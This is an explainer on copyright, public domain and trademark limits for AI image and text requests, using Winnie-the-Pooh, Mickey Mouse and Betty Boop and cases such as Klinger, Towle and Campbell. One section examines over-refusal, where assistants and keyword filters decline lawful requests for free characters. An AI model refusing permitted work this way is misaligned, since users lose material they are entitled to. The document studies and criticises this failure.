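# How AI assistants should handle requests on the line between free and protected works

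## What makes a request fall on a fine legal line?

Some requests to AI assistants come close to the limit of what copyright and trademark law allow. Suppose a user asks an assistant to draw Winnie-the-Pooh for a birthday card. In the United States, anyone may draw the bear from the first Pooh book, published in 1926. But the bear most people picture, in a small red shirt, comes from later versions whose rights Disney holds. The request doesn't make clear which bear the user wants, and the user may not know that there are two.

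Whether a picture of Winnie-the-Pooh is lawful depends on the version, the use, the country and the date. A. A. Milne gave his bear no shirt. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, the shirt first appeared on a picture record in 1932, and IPWatchdog's *How ‘Public’ is the Public Domain?* (2022) treats it as a protected addition, to which Disney acquired the rights in 1961. The use matters because a parent who prints one card at home misleads nobody about who made it, while a shop that sells a thousand cards with the bear's name on them may lead buyers to think Disney made them. Private use removes most of the trademark problem, but it does not by itself excuse copying the later bear with the shirt.

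Even the shirtless Winnie-the-Pooh can be free or protected depending on the country and the date. In Britain, copyright lasts for the creator's life plus 70 years. Milne died in 1956, so his stories become free there on 1 January 2027, as the UK Intellectual Property Office's *A bear of very little copyright* (2025) explains. Until then, a new story about his characters written in London needs a licence. E. H. Shepard, who drew the pictures, died in 1976, so his drawings stay protected in Britain until 1 January 2047. Copying one of his drawings from the 1926 book onto a card needs a licence in London but not in New York.

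### Copyright, public domain, adaptation and trademark

Copyright is the time-limited right to control the copying and adaptation of an original work. It begins automatically when someone creates the work. It covers the particular way an author expressed an idea, but leaves the idea itself free for everyone to use. For example, a bear who is fond of honey is an idea, while Milne's sentences and Shepard's drawings are expression.

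A work is in the public domain when no copyright protects it, so anyone may copy or adapt it without permission or payment. Most works enter the public domain when their copyright runs out. Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, or official works of the US government, such as NASA's photographs.

An adaptation is a new work based on an older one, like a film of a novel. US law calls it a "derivative work". Anyone who adapts a protected work needs a licence from the owner, so Disney made its Pooh films under an agreement with Milne's estate. Adapting a free work requires nobody's consent. In both cases, the adapter gets new protection only for what they add. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor interviewed in Harvard Law Today's *Harvard Law I.P. expert explains how Disney has influenced U.S. copyright law*, gives the example of Cinderella. Disney owns what it added to the old tale, chiefly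 the visuals, and anyone else may still make a "Cinderella in space".

A trademark is a sign, such as a name or figure, that tells buyers who makes a product. Camus, in *Trademark’s Role After Copyright Expiration*, lists logos, slogans, colours, sounds and packaging among the things that can serve as one. A trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it in trade. It is also a narrower right than copyright, because its owner can object only where buyers are likely to be confused about who made or sponsored the product, not to copying as such. Pooh is both a character in a book and a brand on lunchboxes, so the trademark can remain in force after the book's copyright expires.

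### The US term as a formula

For older published works the American term is simple enough to calculate. The statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, gives them 95 years from the date on which copyright began, and a further clause extends every term to the end of its last calendar year. A work published at any time in year Y therefore stays protected through 31 December of year Y + 95. It becomes free on

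1 January of year Y + 96.

By this formula, Milne's 1926 book entered the public domain in 2022, as Jenkins (2022) reports in *Public Domain Day 2022*. *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon in which Mickey Mouse made his screen debut, followed in 2024, and Fortune (2023) announced its release for the start of that year. In any year N, works published in N − 96 or earlier are free. In 2026 that means works from 1930 or earlier, as Jenkins and Boyle (2026) confirm in *Public Domain Day 2026*. Works from 1931 follow on 1 January 2027, and *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2027?*, from The Public Domain Review, includes Charlie Chaplin's film *City Lights* among them.

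Many works became free decades before the formula's date because American owners once had to print a copyright notice on a work and renew the copyright after 28 years. Jenkins estimates that 85% of authors did not renew. Grant Wood's 1930 painting *American Gothic*, for example, entered the public domain in 1958 rather than 2026. For published books, films and drawings of that period, the formula therefore gives the latest possible date. An assistant that relied on it alone would treat many free works as protected, though it would seldom make the opposite mistake.

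Old sound recordings stay protected longer than the formula predicts because Congress gave them a separate schedule. Recordings from 1925, for example, became free in 2026, five years later than under the formula. The formula also doesn't fit most works created since 1978, which US law usually protects for the author's life plus 70 years.

### Three lines

Requests like the one for the birthday card fall near one or more of three legal lines.

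One line separates the free version of a character from the protected version. The Mickey Mouse of 1928 is free in the United States, but the Mickey who plays the Sorcerer's Apprentice in *Fantasia* (1940) is not. Santa Clara University's *The Courthouse of Mouse* uses this example to show that when an early work enters the public domain, the later works it inspired do not enter with it. By the copyright-term formula, *Fantasia* becomes free in 2036.

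Purpose also matters when a request uses a protected version of a character. US law has a defence called fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses after a court weighs four factors. It can cover parody, which is imitation that comments on or mocks the work it imitates. Disney's red-shirted version of the bear is protected, but a card that shows him as an exhausted salesman, buried under his own merchandise, has some claim to be parody. A card that shows the same bear holding a balloon above the words "Happy Birthday" has no such claim, because it uses the drawing for its charm and doesn't comment on it.

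The remaining line is between an expired copyright and a trademark still in force. The digital-rights group EFF points out that Disney registered a trademark incorporating a snippet of *Steamboat Willie* in 2022, less than two years before the cartoon's copyright ended. Slashdot's *Fleischer Studios Criticized for Claiming Betty Boop is Not Public Domain* quotes Duke University's explanation that trademark rights stop people from misleading buyers, for example with unlicensed merchandise, but do not stop a new creative work that is clearly unconnected with the owner. That distinction is easy to apply to a novel or a film, but harder to apply to goods such as a birthday card, which is partly a picture and partly merchandise. The National Law Review observes that on goods, a trademark and a mere decoration can be difficult to tell apart.

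### How a company sets an assistant's behaviour

An AI company can decide in several places how its assistant handles such a request. One is a specification, a statement of how its model should behave. The best known is the Model Spec from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior", and OpenAI says it covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely.

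Writing the document does not itself change the model, so developers train the model with examples and scored responses until it behaves roughly as they want. The match is never exact, so a model may refuse a request that its specification permits, or fulfil one that it prohibits.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation with a model. It can supply facts that users leave out. For example, a greeting-card firm that builds its service on someone else's model could state that its customers live in Britain and that it sells the cards it prints. This would establish the country and the intended use before a customer makes a request.

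Many services also run filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request or the finished picture. A filter that blocks the word "Pooh" stops requests for the free version of the bear as well as the protected one. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal comes from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, and each has a different remedy.

### Wrong compliance and over-refusal

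An assistant can fail through wrong compliance, which means producing material that the law or the rule forbids, such as Disney's version of Winnie-the-Pooh for a line of cards to be sold. It can also fail through over-refusal, which means declining a request that both allow, such as one for Milne's original version for an American family.

When an assistant wrongly complies, it first harms the rights owner, who loses a licence fee and some control over the character. It may also harm the user, who printed the cards in good faith and hears from a lawyer, or the AI company. How far the company is liable is in dispute in the American courts, where Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which runs an image generator. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney wants to narrow the suit using a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling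 that limited the "secondary" liability of internet providers, meaning their responsibility for copying that other people do. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The case is still in the evidence-gathering stage. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a judge approved the procedure by which Midjourney will hand over its training images and videos.

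When an assistant refuses a lawful request, the user loses a picture they had every right to. The US Constitution limits how long copyright lasts so that later authors can build on older work, and the public loses part of that benefit when a tool refuses to use free works. But a user who is refused has no claim against anyone and usually gives up, so a company that counts only its own losses will lean towards refusing.

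People made this mistake long before AI assistants did. LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), a repost of an essay by the Duke University scholars Jennifer Jenkins and James Boyle, mentions a report that the makers of the 2023 video game *Spider-Man 2* removed the Chrysler Building because of a copyright claim. If the report is true, they removed it needlessly, because no such claim could have succeeded. US copyright covers only buildings created since December 1990, and even for those it permits pictures of buildings in public view.

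### Why these requests differ from dangerous ones

Companies also train assistants to refuse requests for help with weapons, but those requests differ from requests for pictures of Pooh, first of all in the size and kind of harm they can cause. Instructions for a nerve agent can kill people, and no later payment repairs that. An unlicensed picture of Pooh mostly costs somebody money, which a court can order the copier to pay back.

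The chance of unlawfulness that justifies a refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a request is unlawful, W the harm from wrongly complying and R the harm from wrongly refusing. The average harm is pW from helping and (1 − p)R from refusing, so refusal does less harm only when p is greater than R / (R + W). If W is a thousand times R, a chance of about one in a thousand justifies refusal. If W and R are equal, the assistant should refuse only when the request is more likely unlawful than not. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores options between full help and refusal, but a threshold suited to requests about nerve agents is too low for requests about birthday cards.

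The law is also uncertain, unlike the danger of a nerve agent. The first Mickey, who is now free to use, did not have red shorts. Jenkins and Boyle think an artist may colour his shorts red, since one bright colour on a garment is hardly original enough to own, but they add that "reasonable people could disagree" about where the line falls (LLRX carries the passage). Fleischer Studios' *fact check 2026* (2026) denies that its cartoon character Betty Boop became free in January 2026, whereas Jenkins and Boyle hold that the Betty Boop of 1930 is free whoever owns the later ones. The studio has an obvious interest in its answer, but it concedes that the copyright in her first cartoon may have ended, so the dispute is over what later cartoons added.

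Trademark law is no more settled, so an assistant cannot always look up whether a use is allowed. Tushnet told Harvard Law Today that she expects Disney would sue over a public-domain image on a lunchbox, and that it "should probably lose". She explains that courts have rarely had to decide such cases because Congress lengthened copyright terms, which meant that few works entered the public domain in the past two decades. In 2025, the law firm Morgan & Morgan asked a Florida court to declare that its advertisement with the *Steamboat Willie* character did not infringe Disney's rights. The firm then dropped the suit, and Camus notes that it ended without a ruling.

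Finally, most requests that resemble an unlawful one of this kind are lawful. A user who mentions Pooh may want a summary of a film, a history of the books, a drawing of Milne's own bear or a story about a different bear. In the United States, even a horror film about Pooh is legal if it uses only the free elements, and one has been shown in cinemas. A rule triggered by the character's name would block all of these requests to stop the occasional user who wants to sell bears in red shirts.

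## How can one character be free in one version and protected in another?

Most people see Winnie-the-Pooh as the same bear with or without his red shirt. American copyright law also recognises that a single character can run through many books and films, but the copyrights in those works end in different years. Three federal appeals court decisions, about a car, a detective and Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz, explain most of how the law handles this.

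### When copyright protects a character apart from its story

The copyright in a story also covers its characters if they are distinctive enough. DC Comics, which publishes Batman, tested the limits of this rule when it sued Mark Towle for selling replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. Towle copied the cars from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film and sold the replicas for about $90,000 each. He argued that copyright did not protect the car and that, even if it did, DC did not own the rights in either screen version.

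Judge Ikuta, in *DC Comics v. Mark Towle* (2015), drew a three-part test from earlier cases. The decision comes from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. A character in a comic book, television programme or film has protection of its own if it

- has "physical as well as conceptual qualities";
- is "sufficiently delineated" to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, with consistent traits but not necessarily a consistent look;
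- is "especially distinctive" and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile qualified for copyright protection as a character because it appeared both in drawings and as a physical car, was always a crime-fighting car with bat-like styling and the latest weapons, and had its own famous name. A magician in ordinary magician's clothes would not qualify, because he is a stock figure.

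Changing the drawing alone does not avoid a character's copyright, because traits matter more than looks. Towle pointed out that the Batmobile was an armoured tank in one 1988 comic. Ikuta compared this to a change of costume, like James Bond changing from swimming trunks into a tuxedo. An assistant that draws Batman in a green cape is still drawing a protected character, because the first version of Batman does not become free until 2035.

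DC also won on ownership. It had licensed the series and the film but kept its rights in the underlying character. The film-makers, like anyone who adapts a work, could own only what they added, and Ikuta noted that the addition had to be "more than trivial". Whatever the film took from the comics still belonged to DC, so Towle copied DC's work even though he copied it from the screen. The same rule helps the public once the older work's copyright ends, because whatever a later film took from that work is then free to use.

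### Why a later version protects only what it adds

Arthur Conan Doyle's estate tried to avoid that result for Sherlock Holmes. Doyle published 56 stories and four novels about him between 1887 and 1927, and by the time of the dispute only the last ten stories were still under American copyright. Leslie Klinger had co-edited a book of new Holmes stories, and its publisher, Random House, had paid the estate $5,000 for a licence. When Klinger prepared a sequel, the estate warned the new publisher that it worked with Amazon and other booksellers to "weed out unlicensed uses of Sherlock Holmes". The publisher backed off, and Klinger asked a court to declare that he could use Holmes and Dr. Watson as the free stories portray them.

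The estate argued that Holmes was a "round" character whom Doyle finished only in the last story. On this view, the early Holmes was an unfinished version of a single character, and nobody could copy him until the last copyright ran out. The estate added that no workable standard could protect the character's late development without protecting the completed character. It also said that authors would have less reason to improve their characters if others could copy the early versions.

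In *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014), Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, found no basis in statute or case law for extending a copyright in this way. He relied on an earlier decision about the radio characters Amos and Andy, which held that the copyright in an adaptation covers only "the incremental additions of originality". In the late stories, for example, Holmes has grown to like dogs and readers learn that Watson has married twice. Those details remained protected, but the rest of Holmes was free to use.

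His answer on workability is the most useful part for anyone who has to sort free features from protected ones. A court can protect the difference between the late Holmes and the early one if a reader can tell them apart; otherwise, the late stories added nothing original to the character that could be protected.

The estate was asking for 135 years of protection for the Holmes of the first story. Posner conceded that without it an author might have less reason to perfect an old character, but later authors would have more reason to write because they would need fewer licences. The estate's rule would also reward authors for reusing old characters to prolong their rights. He called the net effect on creativity uncertain, so the decision rests mainly on the estate's lack of any legal ground for its claim.

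### What a film adds to a book

Free and protected elements are harder to separate in pictures than in plots. Gruender (2011), in *Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions*, had to separate them for the 1939 film of *The Wizard of Oz*. Before the film came out, its studio issued posters and photographs of the actors in costume without the copyright notice that the law then required, so those pictures were free from the start. A company called AVELA cut the characters out of them and licensed the images for shirts, lunch boxes and figurines. Warner Bros., which owned the copyright in the film, sued.

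The Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states, asked what the film's copyright protected, what was already free to use from the posters, and which of these each AVELA product used. A product infringed if it used anything that appeared only in the film.

The film's copyright covered only what the film added to L. Frank Baum's book, but the film added a great deal, because prose leaves a character's looks to the imagination. In an example Gruender borrowed from an earlier case, Dashiell Hammett describes the detective Sam Spade in minute detail, yet readers hardly know what Spade looks like, while everyone knows what Humphrey Bogart looked like in the part. So an illustrator may draw Dorothy from the book's description, but may not copy Judy Garland's face, costume and ruby slippers from the film.

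The posters put very little of the film's characters into the public domain. In some of them Dorothy wore a red dress and black slippers, and the Tin Man's face was sometimes metal and sometimes flesh-coloured. Gruender concluded that the pictures did not establish any consistent character, so the public was free to use only those exact images. AVELA could print one of them on a T-shirt, but it could not add the line "There's no place like home", even if the words came from the free book, because the combination evoked the film's Dorothy more strongly than either part did alone. It also could not turn the pictures into figurines. A photograph taken from the front doesn't show how long a nose is, and the figurine makers admitted that their knowledge of the films had guided them.

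Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, criticized the ruling, writing that it "drastically hemmed in the scope of the public domain". Techdirt's *Toto, I Don't Think We're In The Public Domain Anymore* (2016), on a later ruling in the same dispute, complained that the court seized on the flimsiest reason to block everything except direct reproduction. The complaint is stronger against the T-shirt ruling, under which combining two free elements can infringe, than against the figurine ruling, which the makers' own testimony supported.

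Klinger won and AVELA mostly lost under the same rule, because Klinger had fifty free works that portrayed Holmes in full, while AVELA had many inconsistent stills. *Steamboat Willie* is closer to Klinger's case because it shows Mickey moving, working and misbehaving throughout a cartoon, so an artist can put him in new poses and stories without borrowing from a later film.

### Mickey Mouse by layers

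JD Supra's *Disney's Icon Unleashed* describes the Mickey of *Steamboat Willie* as a black-and-white mouse with dot eyes, a rat-like nose and no gloves. He first wore white gloves in the 1929 cartoon *The Opry House*, according to the page of that name from D23, Disney's official fan club. Laughing Place's *19 Classic Disney Shorts Enter Public Domain as Calendar Year 2025 Begins* (2025) reports that the gloves had already appeared on posters and title cards.

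The red shorts are harder to date. Jenkins and Boyle, in the essay that LLRX reposted, place them in later works that are still under copyright. Boing Boing's *Mickey Mouse's red shorts have entered the public domain* (2024) announced that they were already free, based on an early colour poster. Readers in the article's forum thread then argued over whether the poster dated from 1928 or 1929. The difference mattered in 2024, but under the 95-year term, a poster published in either year has been free since January 2025 at the latest.

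| Feature | First appearance | US status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white mouse, dot eyes, bare hands | *Steamboat Willie*, 1928 | Free since 1 January 2024 |
| White gloves | *The Opry House*, 1929; earlier on posters | Free since 1 January 2025 at the latest |
| Red shorts | Disputed: an early poster or later works | Free if the poster is from 1928 or 1929; perhaps too trivial to own in any case |
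| Squeaky voice | A later work than *Steamboat Willie* | Disputed; Jenkins and Boyle think it too trivial to own |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice design | *Fantasia*, 1940 | Protected until the end of 2035 |
| Other redesigns | Various dates | Original additions from 1931 onwards generally protected |

Advice about Mickey goes out of date quickly. The New York State Bar Association's *Steamboat Willie Enters Public Domain* cites gloves as an example of something the 1928 version lacked. That warning was sensible in 2024, but an assistant that still avoided gloves in 2026 would be refusing a free feature. LLRX reports that 24 Mickey cartoons and six comic strips are now free because their full copyright terms ended.

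### Winnie-the-Pooh by layers

Pooh has fewer versions, but the free one differs more from the familiar one. Only the 1926 book became free in 2022, as Jenkins notes, and it shows Pooh in black-and-white line drawings. Tigger first appeared in *The House at Pooh Corner* in 1928, as Reason's *Why Ryan Reynolds Can Use Winnie-the-Pooh To Sell You a Phone Plan* notes, so he has been free since 2024.

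Reason and Plagiarism Today's *What Winnie-the-Pooh Lapsing into the Public Domain Really Means* (2022) date Pooh's red shirt to 1932, but *What's New in the Public Domain and What it Means for You*, from the law firm Norris McLaughlin, dates the shirt and the yellow fur to 1931. The shirt therefore becomes free on 1 January of either 2027 or 2028, and the later date is the safe one to use until someone produces a record from 1931.

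| Feature | First appearance | US status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooh as a line-drawn bear without the red shirt | *Winnie-the-Pooh*, 1926 | Free since 1 January 2022 |
| Tigger | *The House at Pooh Corner*, 1928 | Free since 1 January 2024 |
| Red shirt | 1931 or 1932 | Treated as protected until the end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Disney film design, dialogue and songs | First film, 1966 | Protected until at least the end of 2061 |

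From 2028 an American artist will certainly be free to draw Milne's bear in a red shirt. For more than thirty years after that, the artist will still need a licence to copy the face and proportions that Disney gave the bear in 1966.

### Turning the layers into a procedure

The court decisions and the tables suggest a procedure that an assistant, or a careful person, could follow for each request.

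1. List the features that the request asks for, including those it only implies.
2. Find the first published work in which each feature appeared.
3. Remove the features that copyright still protects.
4. Ask whether what remains still gives the user what they wanted.

Suppose that in December 2026 a user in Ohio asks for a party invitation showing Pooh in his red shirt at a picnic with Tigger. Pooh dates from 1926 and Tigger from 1928, so both are free, and copyright doesn't protect the idea of a picnic. The assistant leaves out the red shirt and avoids Disney's drawing style. The invitation still shows a bear and a tiger sharing a picnic, which is probably all a child's party needs. But if the user wants the invitation to match a set of Disney paper plates, the protected design is the whole point of the request, and an invitation without it would be no use.

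Film-makers already use the free versions of characters and avoid details from the protected ones. *An Attorney's Bread and Butter or Blood and Honey*, from a University of Miami law review, discusses recent horror films based on children's books. Their Pooh wears no red shirt, their Bambi cannot be friends with Disney's rabbit Thumper, and their Peter Pan must save Tinker Bell from poison rather than a bomb.

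In the second step, a feature is dated from its earliest appearance, even if a later one is more famous. Someone who dates Mickey's gloves from a colour cartoon of the late 1930s will withhold something that is free. Dating a feature too early can lead to the opposite mistake of treating something protected as free. One reader in the Boing Boing forum blamed the early date for the red-shorts poster on an auction house that was trying to sell a copy.

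### Where the procedure goes wrong

The procedure can remove too much, because copyright does not cover "merely trivial" variations or elements that are standard for the type of character. Jenkins and Boyle apply this to Betty Boop, the singing cartoon flapper, whose 1930 version had dog's ears. They think a later copyright could not protect changes such as giving her human ears, dressing her as a cabaret singer or updating her singing style. A reader in the Boing Boing forum proposed a rough test in which a hundred artists colour in a black-and-white Mickey. Some of them, the reader said, would choose red shorts without ever having seen the character.

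But copyright requires very little originality. Posner quotes the Supreme Court's phrase "some minimal degree of creativity" and its remark that the required level is extremely low. It is unclear whether adding a red garment meets that standard or is too trivial a change to protect. The argument that Mickey's red shorts are free might also apply to Pooh's red shirt, although putting a shirt on a bear who had none changes more than colouring in shorts that were already there. No court has ruled on either garment. An assistant will be over-cautious if it treats every feature added in a later version as protected, but it will sometimes be wrong if it decides for itself which changes are trivial.

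The procedure also assumes that features can be cleanly separated, but a later work often mixes its own inventions with borrowed ones. Jenkins and Boyle give the example of a 1934 comic in which Mickey fights Rumplewatt the Giant. Nobody renewed its copyright, so whatever it introduced is free, including a gnome village and a stolen golden goose. But it took other scenes from the 1933 cartoon *Giantland*, which is still under copyright, and those scenes remain protected even inside the free comic. A procedure based only on the comic's own status would wrongly treat these older scenes as free.

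An image generator makes this mixing harder to notice. If it has learned what Mickey looks like from pictures of every period, it may fill a gap in the 1928 design with a detail from 1940. AVELA's figurine makers did much the same when they started from free photographs and filled in the rest from memory of the films. Asking for the "1928 version" therefore doesn't guarantee a picture with only 1928 features, and someone still has to check the result for later ones.

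A request that gives only a name, such as "draw Betty Boop", is harder still because it mentions no features for the first step to list. The name itself is no obstacle, because copyright doesn't protect names. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Happy Public Domain Day to All Who Celebrate* notes that the 1930 character had no name until the following year, and Reason's *Betty Boop Enters the Public Domain but Only as a Dog* (2026) adds that she was not fully human until January 1932. Most people who type her name are picturing the human version. An assistant that draws the singer with dog ears uses only free material but may not give them what they wanted.

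The owner and its critics disagree about how much those two Bettys differ. Fleischer Studios calls the 1930 figure a "precursor" and claims a copyright in the "fully developed" character that followed. If the studio means that the basic character stays protected until the copyright in her last improvement expires, it is making the argument the Doyle estate lost. If it means only that new features have their own protection, Posner would agree, and the dispute is over which features are original enough. Towle's case partly supports the critics. A character who remains the same after changing from swimming trunks to a tuxedo may also remain the same after a change of ears, and Ikuta doubted, without deciding, that any part of a new version of a character could be separately protected.

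It is also unclear who owns the later Betty, though this doesn't affect the 1930 version. The original studio sold its rights in the 1940s, and today's Fleischer Studios is a separate company that later tried to buy them back. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Upcoming War Over Betty Boop* (2025), the new company sued AVELA in 2006 over shirts with restored Betty Boop art. In 2011 an appeals court found that the chain of ownership was broken. Jenkins and Boyle allow that the new company may have acquired some rights since.

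### What trademark still forbids

A picture made only of free features can still raise trademark problems if it is used as a brand. Ruth Okediji, a Harvard law professor quoted by Michigan Public (2024), says that Disney and other companies use trademarks to extend their control. A trademark has no fixed end date, so without some limit, an owner could keep the public from using a free character forever.

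The Supreme Court limited the use of trademark to protect works whose copyright has ended in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright in a television series about the Second World War lapse. Dastar, a video company, copied and edited the series and sold it under its own name. Fox said that this misled buyers about the origin of the tapes. The Court unanimously held that "origin" in the trademark statute means the maker of the physical goods, which in this case was Dastar. If the word also covered whoever created the content, the Court reasoned, trademark would become "a species of mutant copyright law" with no end date. EFF quotes the Court's description of copyright as a "carefully crafted bargain", under which the public may use a work freely once the copyright expires.

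*Dastar* protects people who copy an expired work, but it does not let them suggest that the old owner made or approved the result. Fleischer Studios has trademarks in Betty Boop's name and in drawings of her for particular goods, including jewellery, backpacks and dolls. Jenkins and Boyle, who reject most of the studio's copyright claim, agree that someone else who used her as a brand on such goods could confuse buyers. But the registrations cover only the listed products, and other companies have registered the plain word "Boop" for coffee mugs and pet stores.

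The owners' case is strongest on merchandise. After decades of licensed goods, many shoppers who see Mickey on a shirt will assume that Disney sold or approved it, and trademark law exists to prevent that assumption when it is false. Courts have sometimes agreed. *Overlapping Trademark and Copyright Protection*, an article in the Illinois law review, describes a ruling that an unauthorised seller of shirts printed with Disney characters had infringed both copyright and trademark rights. Fleischer Studios correctly adds that its trademarks survive the end of the copyright in *Dizzy Dishes*, Betty's first cartoon, but this doesn't broaden them.

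Critics reply that owners often claim more rights than they have. Jenkins and Boyle say that a new film or novel about the 1930 Betty may even put her name in the title if buyers aren't misled. They suggest putting the real maker's name on the cover or title screen, with a prominent disclaimer, to avoid confusion. They also warn that people pay for licences they don't need because a fee costs less than a lawsuit. Posner noticed the same incentive in the Holmes case, where he called the estate's demands "a form of extortion" and awarded Klinger his legal fees.

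The law is least settled when a character is used to decorate goods. The Illinois article describes a dispute over the comedy team the Three Stooges, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a film to include a clip from one of their free films but suggested that putting their image on T-shirts might be different. Under the first AVELA ruling, copyright did not prevent the company from printing free Oz pictures on shirts, but the trademark claims were still undecided.

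Because of trademark, an assistant also has to consider how a character will be used, not just which of her features date from which year. A drawing of the 1930 Betty, dog's ears included, can illustrate a short story without difficulty. The same drawing on the label of a new range of handbags called "Betty Boop" would invite a trademark claim from Fleischer Studios, regardless of her copyright status.

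## When is a parody or imitation lawful, and when is it a copy?

A cartoonist who wants to mock Disney's Pooh has to draw the red shirt, or readers won't know which bear the joke is about. American law allows for this through the fair use defence, which courts apply case by case. Other countries have their own rules on parody and pastiche.

### The four factors

The US Copyright Act lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes of fair use. It then tells courts to consider four factors:

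1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market.

Courts weigh the four together, and the copier normally has to prove the defence.

The leading case on parody began in 1989, when the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote its own version of Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group offered to pay for permission, but the publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused. 2 Live Crew released the song anyway and had sold nearly 250,000 copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. An appeals court ruled against the group because its song was commercial and took the heart of the original. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the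 full decision.

On the first factor, Justice Souter asked whether the new song merely replaced the old one or added something with "a further purpose or different character". Lawyers call the second kind of use "transformative". Orbison's singer daydreams about a beautiful stranger, and his wish comes true. 2 Live Crew answers with taunts, a demand for sex and relief at escaping fatherhood. Souter thought listeners could reasonably hear this as a comment on the original's naivety, and he declined to judge the comment's quality. The group's profits were only one consideration against it, because people also do most of the things on the statute's list for money.

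The second fair use factor, the nature of the original work, gives creative works like Orbison's song the strongest protection. It rarely matters in parody cases because parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works.

On the third factor, Souter reasoned that a parody has to "conjure up" its target, and that the song's most famous part does this best. 2 Live Crew took the first line and the opening bass riff, then wrote its own words. He found that the group had taken no more of the lyrics than it needed, but left the lower court to decide whether it had repeated the riff too often.

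The fourth factor covers only the harm done when people buy the copy in place of the original or a licensed adaptation. If a parody is so cutting that nobody wants the original any more, copyright gives the owner no remedy. Souter added that there is no protected market for parodies, because authors seldom license mockery of their own work. But 2 Live Crew's song was also rap, and Acuff-Rose might have licensed a straight rap version. Neither side had offered evidence about that market, so this question also went back to the lower court.

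The Supreme Court therefore never declared the song lawful. It held that a commercial parody can be fair use and that courts may not presume otherwise. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but wanted doubtful cases to go against "the self-proclaimed parodist". He warned that almost any modern remake of an old song can pass for a comment on the original's innocence. His warning applies to assistants too, since any user can add the word "parody" to a request. The word shouldn't count for much either way, because Souter said that a parody needs no label and refused to presume that a parody is fair.

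### Parody and satire

Parody has a stronger claim to borrow than satire because it needs the particular work it copies. A satirist can mock a politician without using anyone else's song. Justice Souter wrote that satire "can stand on its own two feet", so the satirist has to justify borrowing at all.

*The Cat NOT in the Hat!* retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss, the children's author. The Ninth Circuit rejected the parody defense because the book imitated Seuss without ridiculing him. It commented on the trial and used the Cat to get attention.

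Souter conceded that parody often shades into satire when a writer mocks society through its famous works. Kennedy accepted that a parody may mock society as long as it also targets the original.

Satire is sometimes fair use too. In a footnote, Souter wrote that the target matters less when the new work is unlikely to replace the original, for example because it borrows little or reaches few people. A satirical song performed once at an office party therefore has a better claim to fair use than the same song on a streaming service.

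### What the Warhol case changed

After *Campbell*, many lower courts looked mainly at whether the copier had added "new expression, meaning, or message", according to JD Supra's *US Supreme Court Refocuses the Test*. That reading favoured artists who reworked other people's pictures, since a new picture nearly always has some new meaning.

In *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that adding new meaning to a work is enough to make copying it fair use. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use one of the photographs a single time, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made that illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, an orange portrait, to the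 publisher Condé Nast for $10,000. It appeared on the cover of a magazine about Prince, and Goldsmith received nothing.

The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a photograph of a vulnerable young man into a comment on celebrity. Justice Sotomayor, writing for seven of the nine justices, replied that new meaning is relevant but not enough by itself. A film of a novel adds plenty of new meaning, but the novelist still has the right to license it. If new meaning were enough, owners would lose most of their control over adaptations.

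Sotomayor looked at how the foundation had used Warhol's portrait. Both the photograph and the portrait had illustrated magazine stories about Prince and earned licence fees. When two works share a commercial purpose, the copier needs a good reason for borrowing, and the portrait made no comment on Goldsmith's photograph. The Court decided only the first fair-use factor, and only for that one licence. Sotomayor said the analysis might differ if the same portrait appeared in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol.

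Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, and predicted that the decision would "make our world poorer". She argued that any magazine editor could see how differently the two pictures portrayed Prince. Sotomayor answered that an editor might also prefer an unauthorised sequel to the original story, but that the preference wouldn't make the sequel fair use.

The decision leaves the legal position of true parody roughly as it was under *Campbell*, because a parodist has a reason to borrow that particular work. It makes tributes, remixes and satire harder to defend, since their makers often borrow a work only because it is famous or attractive.

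### Two books, two outcomes

Two appeals court cases show how much the reason for borrowing matters. In both of them the copier took a great deal.

Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind* (1936) as the diary of Cynara, a former slave. Randall used fifteen of Mitchell's characters and thinly renamed most of them. Scarlett O'Hara became "Other" and Ashley Wilkes became "Dreamy Gentleman". She also took famous scenes and much of the plot for the first half of her book. SunTrust, the bank that managed Mitchell's copyright, persuaded a court to stop publication.

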